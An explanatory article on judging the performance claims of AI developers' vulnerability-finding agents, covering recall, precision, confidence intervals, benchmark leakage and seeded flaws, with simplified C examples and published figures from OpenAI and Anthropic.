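# Checking the performance claims made for AI developers' vulnerability-finding agents

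## The agents and the figures published about them

A vulnerability-finding agent is a program that uses a large language model to search source code for security flaws, check its findings and suggest repairs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such agents. OpenAI launched its agent as Aardvark in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. In the spring of 2026 it gave about 50 partner organisations access to one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, but did not at first release it to the public. Google has Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes fixes.

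AI developers publish figures on how well their vulnerability-finding agents work. Security teams choosing a tool have to act on these figures, as do the maintainers who decide which reports and patches an open-source project accepts. The figures are hard to compare because a number in the thousands may be a count of suspected flaws, confirmed flaws or repairs, and announcements often call all of them "vulnerabilities".

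### One flaw, and how an agent finds it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. Anthropic lists one in NSS, the library that handles encrypted connections in the Firefox browser, that is small enough to explain whole. When a browser and a website open an encrypted connection, they negotiate a set of optional features called extensions. NSS had room for 22 of them, and there were 23. Much simplified, the code looks like this:

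```c
#define MAX_EXTENSIONS 22
Extension slots[MAX_EXTENSIONS];   /* slots 0 to 21 */

slots[count] = next_extension;     /* if count is 22, no such slot exists */
```

The C language does not stop a program from writing past the end of a list, so the twenty-third extension is written into the memory next to the list. An attacker who can trigger this may be able to crash the program or, with more work and some luck, take control of it. The repair could be as short as changing 22 to 23. If the programmers had mistakenly reserved 230 slots, the program would have had a bug but not a vulnerability, because the mistake would have wasted a little memory without giving anyone a way to attack.

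This flaw is listed in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) as CVE-2026-6772. It also has a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), another public record with its own identifier, so one flaw can add two to a count of identifiers.

These agents work in similar ways, and OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes the method in four steps. The agent begins by reading the whole repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. It uses this to write a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and against whom. For NSS, the threat model would treat anything received from the other end of a connection as possibly hostile.

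Aardvark then scans the repository, starting with its history when a user first connects it. After that, it checks each new commit (a recorded change to the code) against the rest of the code and the threat model. This matters because a commit that added a twenty-third extension would look harmless to anyone who did not also look up the constant. Aardvark reads the code, reasons about it, and writes and runs tests. It does not rely on fuzzing (feeding a program masses of malformed input) or software composition analysis (checking a project's outside components against lists of known flaws). Anything it flags at this stage is a candidate vulnerability.

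The third step is validation. The agent tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. With NSS, it would set up a connection that uses all 23 extensions and watch for a write outside the list. An input that triggers the flaw is called a proof of concept, and is much better evidence than an argument that the code looks wrong. According to OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, Codex Security runs this step only "where possible", so some findings reach the user without being validated. Last, the agent drafts a patch and a person reviews it. The patch protects nobody until a maintainer merges it upstream, into the original project that others copy.

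Larger runs divide these steps among several agents. In a search of the Linux kernel that OpenAI described in November 2026, scout agents picked the parts of the code worth auditing, analyst agents flagged suspicious logic there, and triage agents started virtual machines to reproduce the flaws, according to *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026). Exploit agents then went beyond a proof of concept and tried to turn each flaw into a working attack with the kernel's usual defences switched on. Anthropic offers its customers a comparable harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The harness helps Claude map the code, start scanning subagents, triage their findings and write reports, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Any figure for such a system therefore measures the model and its harness together, including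 any filtering the harness does before a person sees the output.

A finding is a candidate that a person or program has written up as a report. It may be wrong, or it may be a duplicate, describing a flaw that another finding or an earlier report already covers. Triage is the work of checking for both problems. The developers use these terms more loosely, and Anthropic uses "findings" for everything from an unchecked candidate to a patched flaw.

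### Recall, precision and two false positive rates

Suppose someone runs an agent over 1,000 commits, 50 of which contain a vulnerability. The list of those 50 is the ground truth. The agent flags 60 commits and is right about 46 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

| | The commit has a vulnerability | The commit is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent flags it** | 46 | 14 |
| **The agent does not flag it** | 4 | 936 |

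Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that the agent finds, here 46 of 50, or 92%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 46 of 60, or 77%. Neither determines the other. An agent that flagged all 1,000 commits would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%.

"False positive rate" has two meanings. Strictly, it is the share of clean items that the agent wrongly flags, here 14 of 950, or 1.5%. Developers often use it to mean the share of the agent's reports that are wrong, here 14 of 60, or 23%. A reviewer using a tool with a strict false positive rate of 1.5% may therefore still find that nearly a quarter of its reports are wrong.

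In software that people use, nobody knows the bottom row of the table, because a vulnerability that the agent missed stays unknown until someone else finds it. Measuring recall therefore requires a test repository whose flaws are already known, either because earlier researchers found them or because the testers planted them (seeded flaws). OpenAI calls its test repositories "golden". Measuring precision requires only the top row and a competent person to check it. Most of the published figures, though, are counts of flagged items, made at different points in the checking, rather than ratios.

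### Where the counts come from

Anthropic shows those points more openly than most. Its public dashboard follows the flaws that its models have flagged in open-source software, and on 2 November 2026 it gave these numbers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
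| Reported to maintainers after the review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Reported in all, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |
| Identifiers issued (230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs) | 733 |

Anthropic sends candidates along two routes, so each number is not simply what remains of the one above it. Some candidates go to six outside firms, which reproduce each issue, judge whether it is real and how severe, and write a report on the ones they confirm. Others go straight to the maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that these direct reports, which make up 63% of everything reported, may contain false positives. Many flaws that the firms have confirmed are still waiting to be reported, which Anthropic attributes to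 limited capacity. More than four in five candidates (31,590) have had no outside review.

Likewise, neither of the last two rows is a subset of the other. Anthropic counts an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and one flaw can have both kinds of identifier, so the number of identifiers (733) can exceed the number of patches (629).

Anthropic counted 23,019 candidates in May 2026, and the total has since risen by about 65%. The number of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers nearly tripled, from 1,129 in May to 3,225 at the start of November. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published newer totals later that month, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, dated 30 November, still gives 5,087 reported and 629 patched.

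OpenAI's Linux figure is also what remained after several stages. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, gives a headline figure of 948 vulnerabilities that allow local privilege escalation, meaning that someone with an ordinary account on a machine can become its administrator ("root"). According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million*, the system began with 2,308 candidates, reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated environments and built 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI then analysed the variants and reduced these to 948 distinct flaws. Researchers reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

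OpenAI wrote that its system had "validated and generated patches for" the 948, which Leong described as "found and fixed". But according to Radar Digital, 61 had fixes in the kernel when the ten days of running and analysis ended, another 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Linux developers did some of this work independently.

### Three grades of checking

How far can someone outside the company test such a number? It helps to separate three grades.

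A figure is *traceable* if an outsider can look up the things it counts in public records. When OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its agent's work had led to fourteen CVEs, it added a list of examples with their identifiers. The list contains sixteen. The two extra may be the two that OpenAI describes as having "dual reporting", but a reader can see the discrepancy and ask about it. Outsiders can also start from public records and make their own count. Patrick Garrity of the security vendor VulnCheck searched CVE records, GHSAs, Linux commits and Anthropic's own ledger for flaws credited to the company. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a total of 442 CVEs, well above the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard.

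A figure is *repeatable* if an outsider can run the measurement again with the same test material, agent and scoring rule. OpenAI's published scores on CyberGym are close to repeatable. CyberGym is a public benchmark that tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and anyone with access to the model can try it. The Linux run is harder to repeat because OpenAI used a model that it had not yet released, and one pass cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

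A figure is *independently measured* if someone outside the company measured it. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through two simulated multistep cyberattacks, and Anthropic cites the institute's report that no earlier model had completed both. This is good evidence of the model's skill in attacking systems, but it does not measure how many flaws the model finds or misses in a codebase.

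Here are the main claims by OpenAI and Anthropic, with the grade that each one allows.

| Date | Claim | Source | Grade of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Aardvark found 92% of the known and seeded flaws in golden repositories | OpenAI | None: OpenAI did not name the repositories |
| October 2025 | Ten CVEs for flaws that Aardvark found in open-source projects | OpenAI | Traceable in principle, but OpenAI did not list the ten |
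| March 2026 | Codex Security made 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 1.2 million commits over 30 days | OpenAI | None: the code belongs to beta testers |
| March 2026 | False positive rates fell by more than 50% during the beta | OpenAI | None |
| March 2026 | Fourteen CVEs | OpenAI | Traceable |
| May 2026 | Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities | Anthropic | None for the total |
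| June 2026 | Over 500,000 Codex Security findings automatically determined to be fixed, and over 70,000 marked as fixed by human reviewers | OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) | None |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym | OpenAI | Repeatable, with access to the model |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | Anthropic | None for most of them |
| 2 November 2026 | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed candidates valid (94.2%) | Anthropic | Independently measured, by firms that Anthropic engaged |
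| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 flaws reported, 629 patched | Anthropic | Traceable in part |
| 2 November 2026 | 733 identifiers | Anthropic | Traceable in part |
| 4 November 2026 | 948 distinct Linux kernel flaws, each with a working exploit | OpenAI | Traceable in part, as fixes and discussions become public |

Outsiders can trace only part of Anthropic's total because much of the detail is secret, most of it deliberately so. By convention, researchers hold back the details of a new flaw for up to 90 days so that users can update first. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash commitment for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. This is a short fingerprint that anyone can later use to check the full document. Anthropic's ledger held 7,349 of these commitments on 2 November. Once Anthropic has sent the report to the maintainer, the entry also shows the discovery date, the status and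 the severity assessments. The project's name and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure window closes, so outsiders can trace more of the total each month. The traceable part is small for now. VulnCheck found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, about a third of the 629 patches Anthropic counts.

The 94.2% is the hardest row to grade. Firms outside Anthropic reproduced the flaws and rejected some, which is more outside checking than most of the other rows had. But Anthropic engaged the firms, gives priority to the candidates that look most severe, and publishes the result itself. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic's choice of what the firms judged as well as the firms' verdicts.

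## Reading a recall figure

The 94.2% figure measures precision, and the firms' review could not show what Claude had missed. OpenAI's best figure for Aardvark does account for misses. OpenAI reported when it launched the agent in October 2025 that Aardvark had found 92% of the "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in its golden repositories, "demonstrating high recall and real-world effectiveness".

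Some press coverage changed this claim. SC Media's *New OpenAI Aardvark agent automates vulnerability management* called it "92% accuracy". Accuracy is the share of all an agent's judgements that are right, including decisions not to flag clean code. In the invented example of 1,000 commits above, the agent had a recall of 92% and an accuracy of 98%. An agent that flagged nothing would have been 95% accurate. eSecurity Planet's *Aardvark* reported that the agent had outperformed traditional scanning tools in both recall and precision, but OpenAI's announcement contains no comparison with another tool and no precision figure.

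### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI reported the 92% figure in one sentence of its announcement. It did not give the number of flaws in the test, the split between known and seeded flaws, or the rule for deciding that Aardvark had found one. It also did not say how many attempts the agent had, what the runs cost, or how many false alarms the agent raised alongside its correct reports.

OpenAI's March 2026 announcement of Codex Security gives no recall figure. OpenAI's June announcement mentions neither the 92% nor the golden repositories, and reports scores on other benchmarks instead. Some later disclosures give details similar to the missing ones, but for other tests.

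| Missing detail | Nearest thing in OpenAI's later announcements |
|---|---|
| Number of flaws | Nothing in March or June 2026 |
| Split between known and seeded | Nothing in March or June 2026 |
| Rule for counting a flaw as found | August 2026: an outline of the scoring for a different internal test |
| Number of attempts | Nothing in March or June 2026 |
| Cost | November 2026: $1.2 million for one run on the Linux kernel |
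| False alarms | March 2026: false positive rates down by more than 50%, with no starting level |

Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI had published the code of its command-line tool but still limited the scanner behind it to approved customers. Even an approved customer would need the golden repositories to repeat the test. The figure is also more than a year old. Aardvark ran on GPT-5 at the time, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

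### The number of flaws

An agent that finds 23 of 25 flaws and one that finds 460 of 500 both score 92%, but the second result is much better evidence because it comes from a larger sample. The flaws in a test are a sample of those the agent might meet, and another sample of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true recall.

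The usual textbook formula works badly for small samples and shares close to 100%. For 23 of 25 it gives an interval of 81% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share *p* of *n* flaws, with *z* = 1.96, it is:

```
centre      =  (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width  =  z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For 23 of 25, the centre is 86.4% and the half-width 11.4 points, so the interval runs from 75% to 98%. The same calculation for other sizes of test gives:

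| Flaws found | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of 12 | 91.7% | 65% to 99% |
| 23 of 25 | 92% | 75% to 98% |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| 460 of 500 | 92% | 89% to 94% |

A score can round to 92% only if the test included at least 12 flaws. OpenAI probably used more, but a reader who has only the percentage cannot rule out a true recall of about two in three.

Some real results rest on even fewer flaws. The developers of dnsmasq, a small program that many networks use to look up addresses, fixed six CVEs in one release. Codex Security had already independently identified vulnerable patterns corresponding to four of them. That is a recall of 67%, with an interval of 30% to 90%. Either an agent that finds most flaws of this kind or one that misses most of them could easily produce that result.

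The intervals are too narrow if the flaws come in clusters, because the formula treats each flaw as an independent trial. An agent that misunderstands how one project handles logins may miss several related flaws there. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of flaws in each repository and ρ measures how strongly results within a repository are correlated. Suppose 100 flaws sit in five repositories of 20 each, and ρ is a modest 0.1. The 100 flaws then carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval widens from 85–96% to 78–97%. No interval corrects for an unrepresentative choice of repositories, so a huge set of easy flaws would produce a narrow interval around an overestimate.

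### Known and seeded flaws in one score

OpenAI combined two kinds of flaw in one percentage. An agent could be much better at one kind than the other without any sign of it in the total, as in this invented case:

| | In the test | Found | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | 80 | 78 | 97.5% | 91% to 99% |
| Known flaws | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Together | 100 | 92 | 92% | 85% to 96% |

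This agent misses three in ten of the flaws that arose in ordinary development, which are the ones a customer cares about. Its total score also depends on the mix of seeded and known flaws. With 20 seeded flaws and 80 known ones, the same agent would have scored about 76%, so testers partly determine the score, even if unintentionally, when they decide how many flaws to plant.

Even just the sizes of the two groups would let readers work out a range for the recall on each. For example, if 20 of the 100 flaws were known ones, anywhere from none to all of the eight misses could be among them, so recall on the known flaws would be between 60% and 100%. Separate percentages would give the exact recall for each group, and OpenAI could publish them without naming any repositories.

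Pooling can also hide differences between types of flaw. The NSS overflow has little in common with a flaw in a web application that lets one customer read another's invoices, and a company that writes web applications needs the score for the second type. In November 2026 OpenAI published results for a new test in which a model looks for flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws, and GPT-6 Astra, the standard model without special security training, found 32.0%. These models are a year newer than Aardvark, and their lower scores don't show that they are worse at finding flaws, because they worked without the source code that Aardvark reads. Recall depends on the test as well as the agent, so figures from different tests are not comparable.

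### When a flaw counts as found

A tester has to decide whether a report describes a flaw on the list. The table applies four possible rules to the NSS flaw, in which 23 extensions go into a list with room for 22. The scores are invented.

| Rule | A report that would pass | Score on 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Right file | Warns of possible memory errors somewhere in the file | 97 |
| Right line | Flags the line that writes to the list, but blames a malformed extension | 92 |
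| Right cause | Explains that there are more extensions than slots | 84 |
| Working trigger | Includes a connection that uses all 23 and makes NSS write outside the list | 71 |

A developer could publish any of the four scores as recall. The first rule is too loose to be very useful, since a programmer who receives a vague warning about a 5,000-line file still has to find the flaw. It also rewards an agent for warning about every file.

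The stricter rules also have problems. The NSS flaw involves two lines, the one that sets the limit and the one that writes to the list. A report that points to the first may explain the flaw fully and still fail a rule that accepts only the second. A person or another language model has to judge whether a report identifies the right cause, and either may be too generous. A rule that requires a working trigger will reject correct reports of flaws that appear only on particular hardware or in an unusual configuration that the sandbox lacks. The dnsmasq result is hard to place on this scale because a "vulnerable pattern" that corresponds to a CVE might be a full explanation of the flaw or only a suspicious piece of code in the right place.

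The CyberGym benchmark has a rule that a machine can apply to check whether an agent has hit the right flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. For each, the agent writes an input, and the testers run it on the versions of the program from before and after the official fix. An input that triggers the flaw only in the old version has very probably hit the right one. However, the agent starts with a description of the vulnerability, so the score measures how often it can reproduce a flaw it has been told about, not its recall in a search.

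OpenAI's August 2026 test is closer to a search. According to OpenAI, the agent gets a repository with a known vulnerability and an open-ended instruction to look for flaws. It earns points for finding severe and actionable flaws, for a working proof of concept and for a good report. New flaws count as well as the known one, so a model could do well without finding the known one. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the less specialised GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI believes was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Yet OpenAI also said that the specialised model was better at finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity, as reported by The Hacker News (2026). Reading the test score as recall would therefore put the two models in the wrong order.

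### Repeated attempts and flagging everything

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an agent may miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. Suppose it has a 40% chance of finding each flaw in a single run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it misses a flaw five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the testers count every flaw found in at least one of five runs, the agent's recall rises from 40% to about 92%.

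Real agents probably gain less than this, because there are some flaws they can't find in any number of runs. If an agent finds half the flaws 80% of the time and the other half never, its recall is again 40% in a single run but only 50% after five. Publishing the scores for both one run and several would therefore also show how much of the agent's failure is due to chance, which more runs can overcome, and how much is due to inability.

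Running an agent five times is fine if the customer's version does the same. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and each adds its own false alarms. The number of attempts, the cost and the number of false alarms all have to come from the same runs as the recall figure.

Recall does not account for false alarms, so a tool that flags every commit scores 100%. In the announcement that included the 92% figure, OpenAI also reported that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. Even if all of those bugs were vulnerabilities, nearly 99% of the reports from a tool that flags every commit would be wrong.

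OpenAI's agent clearly does nothing so crude. During the beta, Codex Security reported roughly one critical or high-severity finding for every 106 commits. But those commits came from customers' code, several months after the test on golden repositories, and OpenAI may have set the agent to be more cautious by then. Most detectors can be adjusted to miss fewer vulnerabilities at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. A developer who tells an agent to report anything suspicious will get higher recall and more false alarms than one who tells it to report only what it can prove.

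### From seeded flaws to real ones

When OpenAI writes of "real-world effectiveness", it is using the flaws on a list to draw a conclusion about flaws that nobody has listed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, formalized this kind of inference in the early 1970s as error seeding. Testers plant errors in a program, search it, and use the share of planted errors they find to estimate how many of the program's own errors, the native ones, remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing tagged fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

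If a search finds a share *s* of the seeded flaws, it has presumably found about the same share of the native ones. So if it found *n* native flaws, the estimated native total is *n*/*s*.

Suppose a team plants 25 flaws in a program and runs an agent that finds 23 of them, giving an *s* of 0.92. The agent also finds 46 native flaws, all confirmed and distinct. The estimated native total is 46/0.92, or 50, so only four should remain, and a team with a deadline might reasonably stop looking.

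The estimate assumes that seeded and native flaws are equally easy to find. Here is what happens if they are not:

| Agent's true recall on native flaws | Native flaws present | Native flaws still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 92%, as the method assumes | 50 | 4 |
| 70% | 66 | 20 |
| 46% | 100 | 54 |
| 23% | 200 | 154 |

In every row, the agent has found 23 of the 25 seeded flaws (92%) and 46 native ones, so the team estimates that there are 50 native flaws in total and four left to find. If the agent's true recall on native flaws is 46%, there are 100 in total and 54 left to find. The estimated total is then half the true figure, but the estimated remainder, which is what the team wants to know, is less than a tenth of the true figure.

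If seeded flaws are easier to find than native ones, the team will expect too few native flaws. Seeded flaws seem likely to be easier if whoever plants them makes small changes in obvious places. If they are harder, the team will expect too many native flaws. Using known flaws instead may also make the team expect too few, since somebody has already found them.

Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can be off for two smaller reasons. With only 25 seeded flaws, the true share found could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%, so the code could contain 47 to 61 native flaws, with one to 15 still unfound. And if ten of the 46 native findings were false alarms, the correct estimate of the total would be 39, not 50. Testers can also estimate the total without planting flaws, from the overlap between two tools' findings, but they then have to decide which findings are duplicates.

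A better way to check the assumption is to run the agent on a program, keep its reports private, and later count how many of the flaws that other people have since found were already in them. The dnsmasq result roughly fits this method, because nobody planted those six flaws. A few hundred such cases would be better evidence of real-world effectiveness than any number of seeded ones, although they too would leave out the flaws that nobody ever finds.

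### What the figure is good for

The 92% is still informative, because OpenAI's Aardvark could have scored badly. If it had found only 30% of the flaws in its test, and those flaws were no harder than real ones, a buyer could have concluded that it would miss most of what mattered. The most likely sources of error in the figure, which are easy flaws, loose matching and repeated attempts, all raise the score. A cautious reader can therefore treat 92% as roughly an upper limit on the share of real vulnerabilities that the October 2025 version of the agent would have found in similar code.

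How impressive the recall figure is depends on what other tools would have scored. The agent adds little if an ordinary scanner finds 90% of the same flaws, but a great deal if the scanner finds 20%. OpenAI could have shown how much the agent adds by running a scanner on the golden repositories and publishing the result.

Fixed tests are most useful when a developer compares versions of its own agent. Many of the doubts above then matter less, because the flaws, the matching rule and the number of attempts can stay the same. OpenAI's June 2026 scores on CyberGym were 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. If both models attempted all 1,507 tasks, the difference is about 57 tasks, which is more than chance would normally produce. On a set of 100 flaws, the same percentage gap would be about four flaws, which could easily be chance.

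The results for individual flaws are even more useful. Suppose an old version of an agent finds 85 of 100 flaws and a new one finds 92. If the new version finds everything the old one did and seven more, the improvement is fairly convincing, because two equally good versions would produce such a one-sided difference only about once in 64 times. But if the new version finds 12 flaws that the old one missed and misses five that the old one found, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The team would also want to look at the five flaws that only the old version found.

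Two models' recall can be compared even when the total number of flaws is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research harness. Neither number is a recall figure, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the kernel contains. But if both models searched the same version, that total is the same for both, and GPT-6 Cyber found and exploited 5.7 times as large a share of it. This is a large improvement if the two runs also had similar budgets.

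Each time developers study the flaws their agent missed in a fixed test set and adjust the harness to catch them, the agent's score on that set becomes a slightly worse guide to how it will perform on code it has never seen. The usual remedy is to keep a second set that the developers do not look at until they have finished. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that precision had risen over repeated scans of the same repositories by different versions of its agent, with 84% less noise in one case. It gave no comparable figures for recall.

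## How the test repositories are chosen

OpenAI measured Aardvark's 92% recall on "golden" repositories containing both known and seeded flaws, but it has not published how it chose the repositories, or their dates, languages or sizes. Tests with published details show that these choices can change recall substantially.

### Known flaws in the training data

A known flaw usually leaves a public trail of advisories, discussions and the commit that repaired it. Language models train on huge amounts of public text and code, so their training data may include the whole trail. A model trained on the patch for the NSS flaw could repeat from that data that the limit of 22 is too low, without counting the extensions. The tester would then score the flaw as found even though the model had not searched for it.

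One way to check for this is to compare flaws that became public before the model's training cutoff (the date at which its training data end) with flaws that became public later. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, made this comparison for four models on the benchmark's 1,507 flaws:

| Model | Reproduced, public before the cutoff | Reproduced, public after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
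| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. This is only mildly reassuring because there are so few newer flaws. If GPT-4.1's true success rate on the newer flaws had been half its rate on the older ones, a comparison this small would have missed the difference about half the time.

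CyberGym's standard task may also hide leakage, because the agent gets a description of the flaw, so remembering the flaw would help it less. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 without the description. It reproduced 3.5% of the flaws overall and five of the 142 newer ones, also 3.5%. These equal rates don't rule out leakage, because five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.5% to 8%.

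The result may not hold for current models, which are much stronger and may have memorized more. The comparison can't be repeated for them on the same flaws. The newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025, so for a model with a later cutoff, the set has no flaws published after the cutoff to compare with the earlier ones.

A repository's history can also reveal the flaws an agent is being tested on. Aardvark scans a project's history when a user first connects it, so if a golden repository includes the commit that fixed a known flaw, the agent can read the fix. Testers can prevent this by removing that commit and all later ones. OpenAI has not said whether the golden repositories include such commits.

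### Flaws that somebody could find

A list of known flaws leaves out those nobody has found, and it reflects the methods people used to find the rest. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* that testing on known flaws may favour tools that work like the ones that found them.

All the vulnerabilities in CyberGym come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so they are memory errors in C and C++ programs that malformed input can trigger. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports that memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, which makes them reasonable to test. But a company that writes web applications in Java would learn little from the score.

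Testers then narrow the list further. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. For V8, they started with 450 security reports and kept the 103 that had a proof of concept, a linked fix, and a flaw they could reproduce in a rebuilt copy of the old version. These conditions are sensible because nobody could score the agents automatically without them, but they also exclude flaws that are difficult to reproduce, which may well be difficult to find too.

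### When the list is wrong

No list of a real program's flaws is complete. An agent that finds an unlisted flaw gets no credit for it in a recall test, and the tester may count it as a false alarm in a precision test.

Across all of Wang and colleagues' runs, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired version of a program, in 60 projects, and CyberGym's before-and-after rule scored every one as a failure. The researchers tried these inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they confirmed nine previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. In 18 other cases, the agent had triggered the right flaw but the official patch was incomplete, so the researchers corrected those entries in the benchmark.

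A scoring rule can also reject correct work even when the list is right. Lee and colleagues applied a rule much like CyberGym's to 464 results that they had confirmed as successful by manual review, and it rejected 204 of them (44%). In some cases the repaired program had stopped with a harmless error, and in others it still crashed because of a closely related flaw. GPT-5.5, the strongest agent, was affected most, with 56 of its 106 correctly triggered Linux flaws rejected. CyberGym's rule probably rejects a smaller share of correct results, because it requires only that the repaired program not crash, whereas Lee and colleagues' version required a clean exit.

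Accepting any crash as proof of a flaw would have inflated the scores on V8, from 49 flaws to 58 for GPT-5.5 and from 23 to 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues instead had a language model judge the evidence from three versions of each program: the vulnerable one, the repaired one and the latest. The model wrongly accepted four of the 464 results and wrongly rejected 13.

Incomplete lists and strict rules lower a score, while leakage and easy flaws raise it. Without knowing the size of each effect, a reader cannot assume that they cancel out.

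### Planting flaws

A tester who plants a flaw knows exactly where it is, and if the flaw is new, no model can have trained on it. But it is hard to make a planted flaw resemble the mistakes programmers make by accident.

LAVA, a tool from 2016, plants flaws automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses. It adds code that saves those bytes and, further along the same path through the program, corrupts memory if they have a particular value. Much simplified, the result looks like this:

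```c
saved = input_bytes(12, 15);      /* added by LAVA */

/* ... the program's own code ... */

if (saved == 0x6c617661)          /* added by LAVA */
    buffer[saved] = 0;            /* writes far outside the buffer */
```

Bundt and colleagues tested how well such flaws stand in for natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers for 733,000 hours of processor time on programs with planted flaws, most of them LAVA's. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted flaws in one set of runs, and 655 when the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each program. The list helped because it contained the values that trigger LAVA's flaws, such as the one in the `if` line above. Natural flaws seldom depend on a single fixed value, so such a list would help a fuzzer much less in ordinary use.

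The programs also contained at least 50 natural flaws that people had already reported, and the fuzzers found none of them. Bundt and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because most of the 50 needed a memory checker that they had not switched on, and 17 needed command-line options that they had not used. In a separate experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural flaws in one of the programs.

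The position of the flaws is better evidence. In the three programs with known natural flaws, 172 of the 204 planted flaws were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The two natural flaws that Bundt and colleagues examined by hand were both at least two functions away from such code.

This study tested fuzzers, and distance from the easily reached code may matter less to an agent that reads the source. But code from an automatic tool may have strange variable names and do nothing useful for the program, so an agent might flag it merely because it looks out of place.

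Testers can avoid such oddities by reverting an old fix, which restores a real flaw. However, the fix is public, so this brings back the problem of training data. Experts can write new flaws modelled on old ones, but this is slow. A language model could write hundreds cheaply, but an agent built on a model from the same family may be unusually good at spotting the kinds of mistake that model tends to write.

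### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The organisers chose the repositories, planted the flaws and scored the entrants. OpenAI has not said who did any of this for Aardvark's test.

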